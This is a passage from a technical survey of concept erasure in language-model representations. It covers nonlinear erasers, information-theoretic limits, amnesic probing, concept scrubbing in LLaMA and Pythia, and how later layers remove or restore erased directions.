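The averages exclude settings where a method broke the limit. The method in the next-to-last row starts with the same projections and takes steps of similar size, so most of the gain seems to come from the restriction to neighbouring directions and the cap on each step.

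The 0.0 probably understates the leakage somewhat, because for each iterative method Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage on the test examples themselves. With 2,400 test examples, sampling error is about one point, so the best of many rounds will tend to look closer to chance than it is. They describe their results as measurements with one kind of probe, not as guarantees.

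### Learning a new representation

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, passes the vectors through a neural network trained to make its output independent of the concept. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the vector and functions of the label. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent.

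Each iteration has two steps. The first trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC with the original vectors and, if available, the task labels high. The second looks for nonlinear functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to keep but not at all with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next iteration. The resulting vectors can have a different number of dimensions from the originals, which makes them hard to put back into a transformer.

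*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) argues that a high HSIC with the original vectors is a poor measure of how much information survives, because it depends on the scale of the vectors and the choice of functions. The paper uses an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns x into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs x from the code and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain the concept.

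The same decoder can also change the concept by reconstructing the vector with a different label. Simai and colleagues tried this at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B to reduce toxicity. When they replaced the original vector with the reconstruction, small errors built up and the generated text became unusable. Adding only the difference between the reconstructions under the two labels to the original vector roughly halved toxicity, but this is steering rather than erasure because it keeps the original vector.

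These are results for BERT vectors of the biographies, with a nonlinear classifier predicting gender:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Single matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | |
| INLP | 95.8% | 75.7% | Yes |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% | No |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Yes |
| Obliviator without task labels | about 56% | about 56% | No |
| Obliviator with task labels | about 56% | about 61% | No |
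| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | No |

The rows come from three papers that used different classifiers, so small differences between them mean little. Simai and colleagues used the strongest classifier, a network with five hidden layers, and reported the highest gender accuracy of three training runs. The 8.5-point difference in profession accuracy between LEOPARD and the autoencoder shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by using only a matrix that can be folded into W_O.

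### Can any edit stop every classifier?

*LEACE* conjectures that any tractable edit that prevents every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept will also destroy other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. It argues that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that in the worst case the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

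A longer version of the XOR example shows the difficulty. Let x have 1,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and let Z be the product of a secret set of 50 of them, with a few labels flipped at random. Any 49 of those coordinates are independent of Z, so deleting one of the 50 would erase the concept and leave the other 999 coordinates intact. But nobody knows an efficient way to find any of the 50 from examples. Deleting coordinates at random until one of the 50 is probably gone would also destroy unrelated information.

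A classifier trained on the same examples could not find the secret set either. The danger comes from a component with information that the eraser lacks. A transformer's later layers might have such information, because they learned to use the vectors while earlier layers were learning to produce them. *LEACE* raises the related possibility that a network trained with erasers in place could learn to encode the concept in a form that the erasers miss.

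The 2026 results show that embeddings from real models are much easier to clean than the worst case, but they do not refute the conjecture, which concerns every possible classifier. Simai and colleagues also tried to predict gender from their biography codes with three other kinds of classifier, and none beat the majority guess by more than 3.1 points. On one set of tweets, however, a nearest-neighbor classifier predicted dialect with 57.3% accuracy, against 50.1% for the majority guess, and so recovered more than their main type of network had.

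They then tested for dependence without a classifier by comparing the HSIC between codes and labels with its value after shuffling the labels. On the same tweets, they found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 codes, but found some in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. If the codes were independent of the labels, about one sample in 20 would show dependence by chance. The codes therefore still contained some information about dialect, but detecting it took thousands of examples. Avitan and colleagues trained their networks on 7,200 examples per language-model setting, so they could also have missed weak leakage.

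An eraser can also fail if someone can undo it. Simai and colleagues applied an affine map that matches the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic text. New classifiers then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers inverted the map, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. A projection avoids this problem because it has no inverse.

### What perfect erasure has to cost

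Even an eraser with unlimited computing power has to give something up. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures this with entropy H, the average number of bits needed to specify a value, and mutual information I, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. If the edited vector x̃ is independent of Z, then

I(x̃; x) ≤ H(x | Z).

An edited vector that reveals nothing about Z can contain at most the information that remains in x once Z is known. In the first XOR example, x has two bits and Z accounts for one of them, so the limit is one bit. Projecting out the first coordinate keeps exactly that much. An eraser that keeps more than the limit leaks information about Z, and the amount leaked is at least the excess.

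The theorem assumes that x has finitely many values and that no value occurs in two classes. Perfect erasure is then always possible if there are more values than classes, though on some datasets no eraser can reach the limit. The paper builds its erasers by matching the probabilities of values in different classes. Finding the best match is NP-hard, but a fast method comes within 0.53 bits for two classes. All this requires knowing the data distribution, which is the exception the conjecture allows.

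Reaching the limit does not guarantee that the surviving information is useful. In the nurse example, where x = (Y, Z) and 80% of women but only 20% of men are nurses, the limit is 0.72 bits, and the product YZ reaches it. YZ is 1 for 80% of women and 80% of men, so it is independent of gender, and a decoder that is also given the gender can recover the profession exactly. But YZ is also independent of profession, so on its own it does not help predict who is a nurse.

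Simai and colleagues prove that an autoencoder keeps as much information as possible if it reconstructs its input perfectly and its code is independent of the concept. In this example, the code would have to be YZ or a relabelling of it, so it would contain no information about profession even though the guarantee would hold.

A different eraser could keep some of that information, but not all of it. If the edited vector is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must label the same share s of women and men as nurses. The error rate is at least the distance from s to 0.8 among women and from s to 0.2 among men. These distances add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 0.3. After perfect erasure, linear or not, a classifier can therefore predict profession here with at most 70% accuracy, compared with 100% from the original vectors.

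## Interventions in running language models

To find out how a model behaves without a concept, researchers erase the concept while the model is running:

1. Run the model on a text up to a chosen layer.
2. Apply the eraser to that layer's vectors.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the remaining layers, whose weights stay the same.
4. Compare the output with that of the intact model, and with the output after removing a random subspace of the same size.

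Removing a random subspace is a control. Almost any edit makes a model somewhat worse, so the damage from removing a concept must exceed the damage from the control to count as evidence that the concept matters.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues named this design amnesic probing in a study whose journal version appeared in 2021. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from BERT, one at a time. In the main experiment, they edited the final vectors, just before the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

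A drop larger than the control's could still come from removing something correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. They therefore ran a second control, attaching each word's true label to its edited vector as 32 trainable numbers and retraining the output layer. If the model had lost only the property, this should restore its accuracy.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after INLP | After INLP, with true labels added |
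|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The intact model was about 94% accurate. Adding the true labels to unedited vectors raised this by 3 or 4 points, so full recovery would be about 97% or 98%. Coarse part of speech passes both controls. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, removing random directions lowered it by about 4, and adding the labels after erasure restored nearly all the accuracy. The result for dependency relations is much harder to interpret, because removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much as INLP did.

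Erasing part-of-speech information mostly damaged BERT's predictions of function words. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, erasing the coarse tags lowered its accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. On nouns, accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%. In one case the model replaced "and" with "rotate". English has few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is one of them leaves very few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

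Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a property and how much erasing that property affected the model. They tested only six properties, which is too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

### The same test with smaller edits

*LEACE* repeated the experiment in 2023 by erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common tag. The LEACE eraser removed 17 dimensions. Erasing with INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that the effect of part of speech is concentrated there.

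The random control in this experiment removed only 18 dimensions, so it cannot show how much of INLP's effect at layer 6 came from removing 360 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had used a control that removed as many dimensions as INLP. Compared with that control, removing coarse part of speech also had its greatest effect on words visible in the input at layer 11, at 41 points. The layer that appears most important may therefore depend on the control as well as the eraser. It also depends on the task, since for hidden words the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. A weak effect at an early layer does not show that the model ignores the concept there, because later layers can restore what the eraser removed.

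Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test on BERT's final vectors with three erasers. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties below, while mean projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12. These are the accuracies at predicting visible words, from a single run:

| Edit | Dependency relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
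|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in those cases. But the control removed more information than INLP did. In a space of 768 dimensions, 779 random directions span the whole space, so removing them gave the output layer the same vector for every word. Elazar and colleagues recorded the same accuracy, 4.67%, after removing 820 random directions in a test on hidden words. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove less than their number suggests.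 In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' test on hidden words, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the data by only 425. The failed control therefore reflects the number of random directions and provides little evidence about whether BERT uses syntax.

The results for mean projection and LEACE are easier to interpret. Removing 45 random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the 45 directions for fine-grained part of speech lowered it by 23 to 29 points. After either method, adding the true labels brought accuracy to nearly 97% for every property, compared with 87% to 97% after INLP.

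Mean projection and LEACE have the same null space, so a retrained output layer could do equally well with either. Yet accuracy was lower after mean projection than after LEACE, by 5.6 points for fine part of speech and 7.3 points for dependency relations. The difference must come from how the existing weights respond to mean projection's larger edit. Some of the drop after LEACE could also come from how these weights respond to the edit, because even the smallest edit that guards the concept changes the representation.

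### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can recompute a concept that was erased at only one layer. *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because it also damages other information, and the damage accumulates from layer to layer until the model produces gibberish.

The erasers have to be fitted in order, because each one changes what the later layers receive. Suppose the difference between the average noun and the average verb at layer 2 is (1, 0) in the intact model, but (0.5, 0.3) once an eraser is active at layer 1. An eraser fitted to the intact model would set the first coordinate to zero and leave a difference of 0.3 in the second. Scrubbing avoids this as follows:

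1. Run all the fitting texts up to the input of the first block, just after normalisation.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and apply it.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the block to get the input to the next one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later block.

Storing the vectors for all the texts between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

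The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven 2023 language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, tagged by a separate program, and tested the models on another four million. They measured the loss in bits per byte. An increase of one bit per byte means that the model assigns each byte of the text half the probability, on average. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same rank at every layer, choosing a new one for each batch of text.

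| Model | Intact | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
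| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss by 1 to 3 bits, while the random control raised it by at most 0.09. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. SAL targets the same covariance but raised the loss more in every model, because it ignores correlations between features and adds no constant to restore the mean. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

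#### Worse than knowing nothing about the context

The last column of the table gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. Three of the Pythia models did worse than this predictor after LEACE, and all seven models did worse after SAL. Removing part-of-speech information cannot explain such a result by itself. If Pythia 12B had been left with no information about the context and had adapted to its absence, its loss would have risen from 0.62 to 2.66 bits. It rose to 3.20, so at least 0.54 bits came from the way the fixed weights responded to the edited vectors.

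Erasure can produce unnatural vectors because it replaces a concept's value with an average that may never occur in real text. Suppose a coordinate c is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, and the two are equally common. Erasure sets c to 0 for both. If one neuron computes ReLU(c) and another computes ReLU(−c), their sum is 1 before erasure and 0 after. A later layer that always received 1 in training now receives 0, so the model's output may change even though the sum never distinguished nouns from verbs.

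A drop in performance therefore shows that, on inputs it did not receive in training, the model needs a linear signal to work normally. This is a form of necessity, but it does not measure the concept's full causal role. If performance does not drop, the concept may still be important, because the model may encode it in a nonlinear form that the eraser misses.

#### Harder controls

The random control matches the eraser in number of dimensions but not in the size of the edit. On average, 17 random dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream contain 0.4% of the vectors' variance, and the directions that separate parts of speech may contain much more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a control matched in energy, the squared size of the edit. Erasing negation from BERT with a one-dimensional LEACE eraser shrank the distances within pairs of near-identical sentences by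 9.9% at layer 11, compared with 0.1% for the matched control. In behavioural tests of whether each erasure affected mainly its own concept, 8 of 11 checks passed.

Another control is to shuffle the labels before fitting the eraser, as *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does with models of brain recordings. Any covariance between the vectors and the shuffled labels is accidental and tends to lie along the directions in which the data vary most. The control therefore removes more variance than erasing a uniformly random subspace would, which makes it harder to mistake an ordinary loss of variance for an effect of the concept.

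### Scrubbing syntax from a small translator

*LEACE* called for tests on concepts narrower than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used scrubbing to test whether a model that handles a new sentence structure relies on syntax to do so. They trained small encoder-decoder transformers from scratch, some to translate English into Japanese and others to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences put such phrases on indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

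The translation model correctly translated 99.9% of sentences of the familiar kind but only 47.0% of the new ones. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a better-performing subnetwork, a subset of the model's existing weights, and found one that translated 91.4% of the new sentences correctly.

They scrubbed two kinds of syntactic information from the subnetwork: phrase boundaries and the dependency relations between words. Scrubbing all phrase boundaries lowered accuracy on the new structure almost to zero in both tasks. Scrubbing all dependency relations had the same effect on the logical formula task but not on translation.

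The more telling test erased only the boundaries used when a phrase modifies an indirect object. A model that handles these sentences by syntactic rules should then fail on all of them, but accuracy fell much less than after the full scrub. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork also relies on some method that does not use syntax. It seems to have learned this method early, because the scrubbed subnetwork's accuracy on translation barely changed after 200 rounds of training, while the unscrubbed subnetwork kept improving through all 500.

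Erasure can also improve a model. In a version of the task where the new phrases modified subjects, erasing the information about modified direct objects raised the subnetwork's accuracy considerably, especially on logical formulas. The subnetwork had apparently tied such phrases too closely to the direct objects in its training data.

The argument for a non-syntactic method holds only if the scrub removed all the relevant syntax. Kumon and Yanaka checked this with a linear probe on the encoder's last layer. In nearly all settings, the probe labelled no sentence entirely correctly, and they infer that nonlinear traces of syntax were negligible. But a linear probe cannot detect nonlinear traces, and it can label many individual words correctly without getting a whole sentence right. The remaining accuracy could therefore still come partly from syntax.

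Their check for collateral damage is more convincing. It used word-by-word translation of content words, which requires no syntax. A linear classifier on the base model's encoder translated every content word correctly in 90.1% of sentences before scrubbing, 88.8% after scrubbing phrase boundaries, and 90.0% after scrubbing dependency relations. The largest drop in any network was about seven percentage points, far smaller than the losses on the main tasks.

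### One direction removed at all 80 layers

Scrubbing fits a new eraser for every layer, whereas Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a single direction throughout the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. The study examined the model's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The prompts were everyday requests with a slightly unkind or inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama responded to 42 of 100 such prompts with a question, as classified by a panel of AI models.

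Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average vectors for the two kinds of reply at layer 40, on the last token of the prompt, and scaled it to a unit vector v. At every layer, the edit replaced each residual-stream vector h with h − (vᵀh)v. Half of the prompts supplied the direction and the other half tested it, and then the halves swapped roles:

| Edit | Clarifying questions, first half tested | Clarifying questions, second half tested |
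|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Direction v removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82, so the result does not depend on a few unusual prompts. The random edit changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first test and 44 in the second, but it was probably a smaller edit. Although the random vector and v both have unit length, the stream's component along the random vector is usually much smaller.

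The edit also shifts the average vector, as does any steering projection that does not restore the mean. If the coordinate along v averages 5 before a clarifying question and 3 before an answer, setting it to zero puts it well below the average for answers. The edit would then push every prompt towards an answer, which could account for part of the fall. A projection that restored the mean would separate the effect of this shift from the effect of removing variation along v.

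Jalal-Kamali also ran the opposite test by adding multiples of v to the stream at layer 40. On 50 prompts, the share of clarifying questions rose from 0% at the strongest negative setting to 40% with nothing added and 86% at the strongest positive setting. Removal tests whether a signal is necessary for a behaviour, while addition tests whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws the same contrast between amnesic probing and activation patching, which copies part of a vector from a run on one text into a run on another. Patching's advantage is that the copied part comes from a real input. At the strongest settings, the vector Jalal-Kamali added was about as long as a typical stream vector at that layer, so the resulting stream vectors were unnatural too.

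### How well erasure estimates a causal effect

None of these experiments had a known right answer to compare with, but a benchmark that Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built in *LIBERTy* does. They specified a causal model for each of three kinds of text, describing, for example, how a disease influences a patient's symptoms. A language model then wrote texts from values chosen for the variables in the causal model. To measure a symptom's effect on a classifier's prediction, they changed the symptom, updated whatever depended on it, and had the language model write the text again with the same template and the same imaginary author. The difference between the classifier's predictions on the two texts is the effect that an explanation method should estimate.

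Researchers tested LEACE on posts describing symptoms. They erased a symptom from the average of a text's token vectors and used the change in the predicted disease to estimate the symptom's effect. They scored these estimates on error and order-faithfulness. Error is the average of three distances from the true effect, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects a prediction more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

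| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Best matching method | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The matching method finds existing texts that resemble the original but differ in the symptom, and compares the predictions for these texts with the prediction for the original. Its average covers five classifiers and the LEACE average covers only three, but the gap between the two averages is large. LEACE ranked the effects no better than guessing on this benchmark.

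A likely reason is that erasing a symptom differs from making a patient's vector represent its absence. If 30% of patients are dizzy, LEACE moves the average vector of dizzy patients to the overall average, which is only 70% of the way to the average for patients who are not dizzy. It also moves the average for the other patients 30% of the way towards the average for dizzy patients. Because the same diseases cause several symptoms, the difference between the two averages includes some evidence of other symptoms, which LEACE removes too.

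Toker and colleagues left LEACE out of their other two datasets, which concern job applications and violence against nurses, because the concepts there have no natural absence. A patient can be free of dizziness, but an applicant without any gender or occupation matches nothing in the data. Changing a concept from one value to another avoids the problem. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared this kind of intervention with concept removal in language models. All the methods traded completeness (how fully they changed the target concept) against selectivity (how well they preserved everything else). Switching a concept's value was more complete and more reliable overall than removing it, even when the two methods were otherwise nearly identical.

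## Following a direction through later layers: removal and return

An edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer. In trained models, later layers sometimes remove directions that earlier layers wrote, and sometimes restore a concept that an edit erased. Researchers study both effects by measuring the same direction, or training a new probe for the same concept, at successive layers.

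### Why a model might clear its own stream

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components perform "memory management" by clearing parts of the residual stream for reuse. They argued that space in the stream is scarce. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and about as many later ones have yet to read from it. An output stays in the stream until something cancels it, so removing outputs that are no longer needed would make room for new ones.

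Elhage and colleagues based their evidence on the model's weights. Besides the heads that appear to write negative copies, they found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. When a direction activates such a neuron, the neuron subtracts some of that direction from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these heads and neurons might delete information only in certain contexts.

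Some designed models must clear intermediate values. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so values left over from one pass can interfere with the next. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a seven-layer circuit for dividing integers in which the last layer only resets intermediate values to zero. Their construction shows why removal can be useful, but it isn't evidence that training produces it.

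### A head whose output disappears

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a stream of width 512. The researchers tracked each component's output with the projection ratio,

PR(a, b) = aᵀb / ‖b‖².

Here b is the output of one component and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means b is fully present in a, and a ratio of 0 means a has no component along b. Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 3). The ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio falls to 0.1. The later head's output has a ratio of −0.9, so that head removed 90% of b.

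On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of one first-layer head stayed at about 1 until the end of the second layer. The third layer's attention then reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. The middle half of the samples ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes wrote more than was needed to cancel the output.

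To test whether the six heads were responding to the early head's output, the researchers subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal was a response to the early head's output. In this patched run, the ratio fell again in the last layer, which suggests that later components also help remove the early head's output.

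The projection ratio tracks only one vector, so it can't show whether the six heads copied some of the information they read into another direction while subtracting it from the original one. Probes trained before and after the third layer would detect this, but the study did not include any.

#### Misreading a head's effect

Removal causes problems for direct logit attribution, a common way of estimating what a head contributes to a prediction. The method multiplies the head's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, which assumes that the output reaches the end of the network intact.

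In GELU-4L, the early head's apparent contributions to the difference between the top two logits correlated at −0.70 with those of the six later heads. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its apparent contribution barely changed when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose between the words. The other heads with high scores on the same prompts lost much of their apparent contribution under this test.

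Measuring a direction at the layer of interest is a safer way to choose where to apply an eraser, because a direction that is strong in a head's output may no longer be in the residual stream at that layer.

### Removal in larger models

The GELU-4L result concerns one head in one small model. Larger models also remove some of what their layers write, though few studies trace the removal to individual heads.

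McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw signs of this removal in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. In their example prompts, when an attention layer strongly raised the logit of the most likely next word, later MLPs lowered it. When the researchers replaced the attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, the MLPs lowered the logit by less. The MLPs' effect therefore depended on the attention layer's output, as in GELU-4L.

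Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B and the residual stream it was added to. After the first few layers, the cosine was mostly negative until about halfway through the network, which means that these layers partly cancelled what was already there. It was positive in the second half. The cosine does not capture what a layer adds in new directions, and Csordás and colleagues warn that it may mislead when features overlap.

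In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that much of the removal happens in the very next layer. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart wrote in unrelated or similar directions. If two adjacent outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 gives a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

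They also tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before it reached the second layer. The second layer's opposition rose almost in proportion.

#### Which directions the next layer removes

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer shrinks changes in all directions equally. They approximated the layer's response to a small change Δ in its input by a matrix J, so the change in the residual stream after the layer is Δ + JΔ. They then computed the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2. If Δ lies along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies the component of the change along that eigenvector by 1 + λ, so it removes that component completely when λ = −1.

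Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty eigenvectors along which the first layer had written most. Where the second layer opposed the first, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the second layer removed some directions entirely and strengthened others. Where the second layer did not oppose the first, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones after gathering more context.

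Even when the symmetric part of J has an eigenvalue of −1, the layer may move the information to another direction instead of removing it. Suppose J has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0). Its symmetric part has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0), so the first coordinate has eigenvalue −1. For Δ = (1, 0), JΔ is (−1, 1), and the change left in the stream is Δ + JΔ = (0, 1), so the layer has moved the contents of the first coordinate to the second.

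These results mean that a direction found at one layer may be temporary. Erasing it there may have little effect if the next layer would have removed it anyway.

#### Values that stay until the end

Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors, remain in the stream much longer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models, counting attention layers and MLPs as separate blocks. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 writes these values and block 62 cancels them by writing values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

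Any of the blocks in between could in principle have subtracted them. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) attributes their persistence to "read-blindness", a mismatch between what layers write and what they read. A component cannot subtract an input-dependent value without first reading it. Similarly, a layer can restore an erased concept only if it can read some trace of it.

### A concept that came back

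The LEACE experiment on AION-1, the astronomy model discussed earlier, shows how quickly this can happen. AION-1 receives nine measurements, mostly of a galaxy's brightness, and 576 image patches, each as a token. Researchers train a small network on its output to predict redshift, which indicates the galaxy's distance. This prediction depends partly on the galaxy's spatial extent. When *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556.

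In the LEACE experiment, the researchers left the images alone and erased spatial extent after the first of the model's 12 blocks. The control eraser came from shuffled labels. New linear probes on the average of the tokens had these R² values on held-out galaxies:

| Stage | Extent, intact | Extent, erased | Redshift, intact | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
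| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| After block 4 | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| After block 8 | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The second block's attention restored spatial extent and most of the redshift information, reducing the redshift loss relative to the intact model from 0.105 to 0.006. The loss then rose again to 0.054 by the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for the control.

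After the second block's attention, a linear probe could read nearly all of the redshift information that was missing at the end, so the eraser had not simply destroyed it. More likely, the later blocks made less use of the altered vectors because their weights had adapted to intact ones during training. The study does not show whether the model recomputed the original representation of spatial extent or formed a different one.

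### How attention can restore a concept

Later attention heads could easily recover galaxy size after the AION-1 erasure because the researchers fitted the eraser to the average of each galaxy's tokens. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is 1 in a patch at the edge of a large galaxy and −1 in a patch at its centre, while a small galaxy has the opposite values. The average over the two patches is 0 for both galaxies. But a head that puts 0.3 of its weight on the edge and 0.7 on the centre outputs −0.4 for the large galaxy and 0.4 for the small one. A linear probe can then read the size from the head's output.

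Fitting the eraser so that the class means are equal at every token position would close this route. If the attention weights a_i are fixed, the average output for a class is

Σ_i a_i W_O W_V E[x_i | Z],

where E[x_i | Z] is the average vector at position i for that class. If these averages are equal across classes at every position, so are the averages of the outputs, and linear guardedness survives the attention layer.

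Real attention weights vary with the input, however, and this is enough to restore a concept. Let the concept z be 1 or −1, and let a text contain two tokens, each with a vector (u, w). One token has u = 1 and the other has u = −1, in random order, and each has w = zu:

| z | Token with u = 1 | Token with u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Because the order is random, every coordinate at either position averages zero for both values of z. The average of the two tokens is also always (0, 0). LEACE therefore removes nothing, whether researchers fit it to separate tokens or to averages.

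Now let a head give each token the score βw and the value u. The score comes from a constant query and a key that reads w. When z = 1, the token with u = 1 has a score of β and the other has a score of −β, so the output is

(e^β − e^(−β)) / (e^β + e^(−β)) = tanh β.

When z = −1, the scores swap and the output is −tanh β, so the head outputs z tanh β in both cases. With β = 1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the outputs for the two classes are ±0.76. With β = 2, the outputs are ±0.96. A linear probe can now read the concept perfectly, although no linear probe could detect it before the attention layer.

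The head succeeds because softmax makes the weights depend on w, and multiplying u by these weights turns a nonlinear relationship between the coordinates into a linear signal. If every token had the same score, the output would be 0 for both classes.

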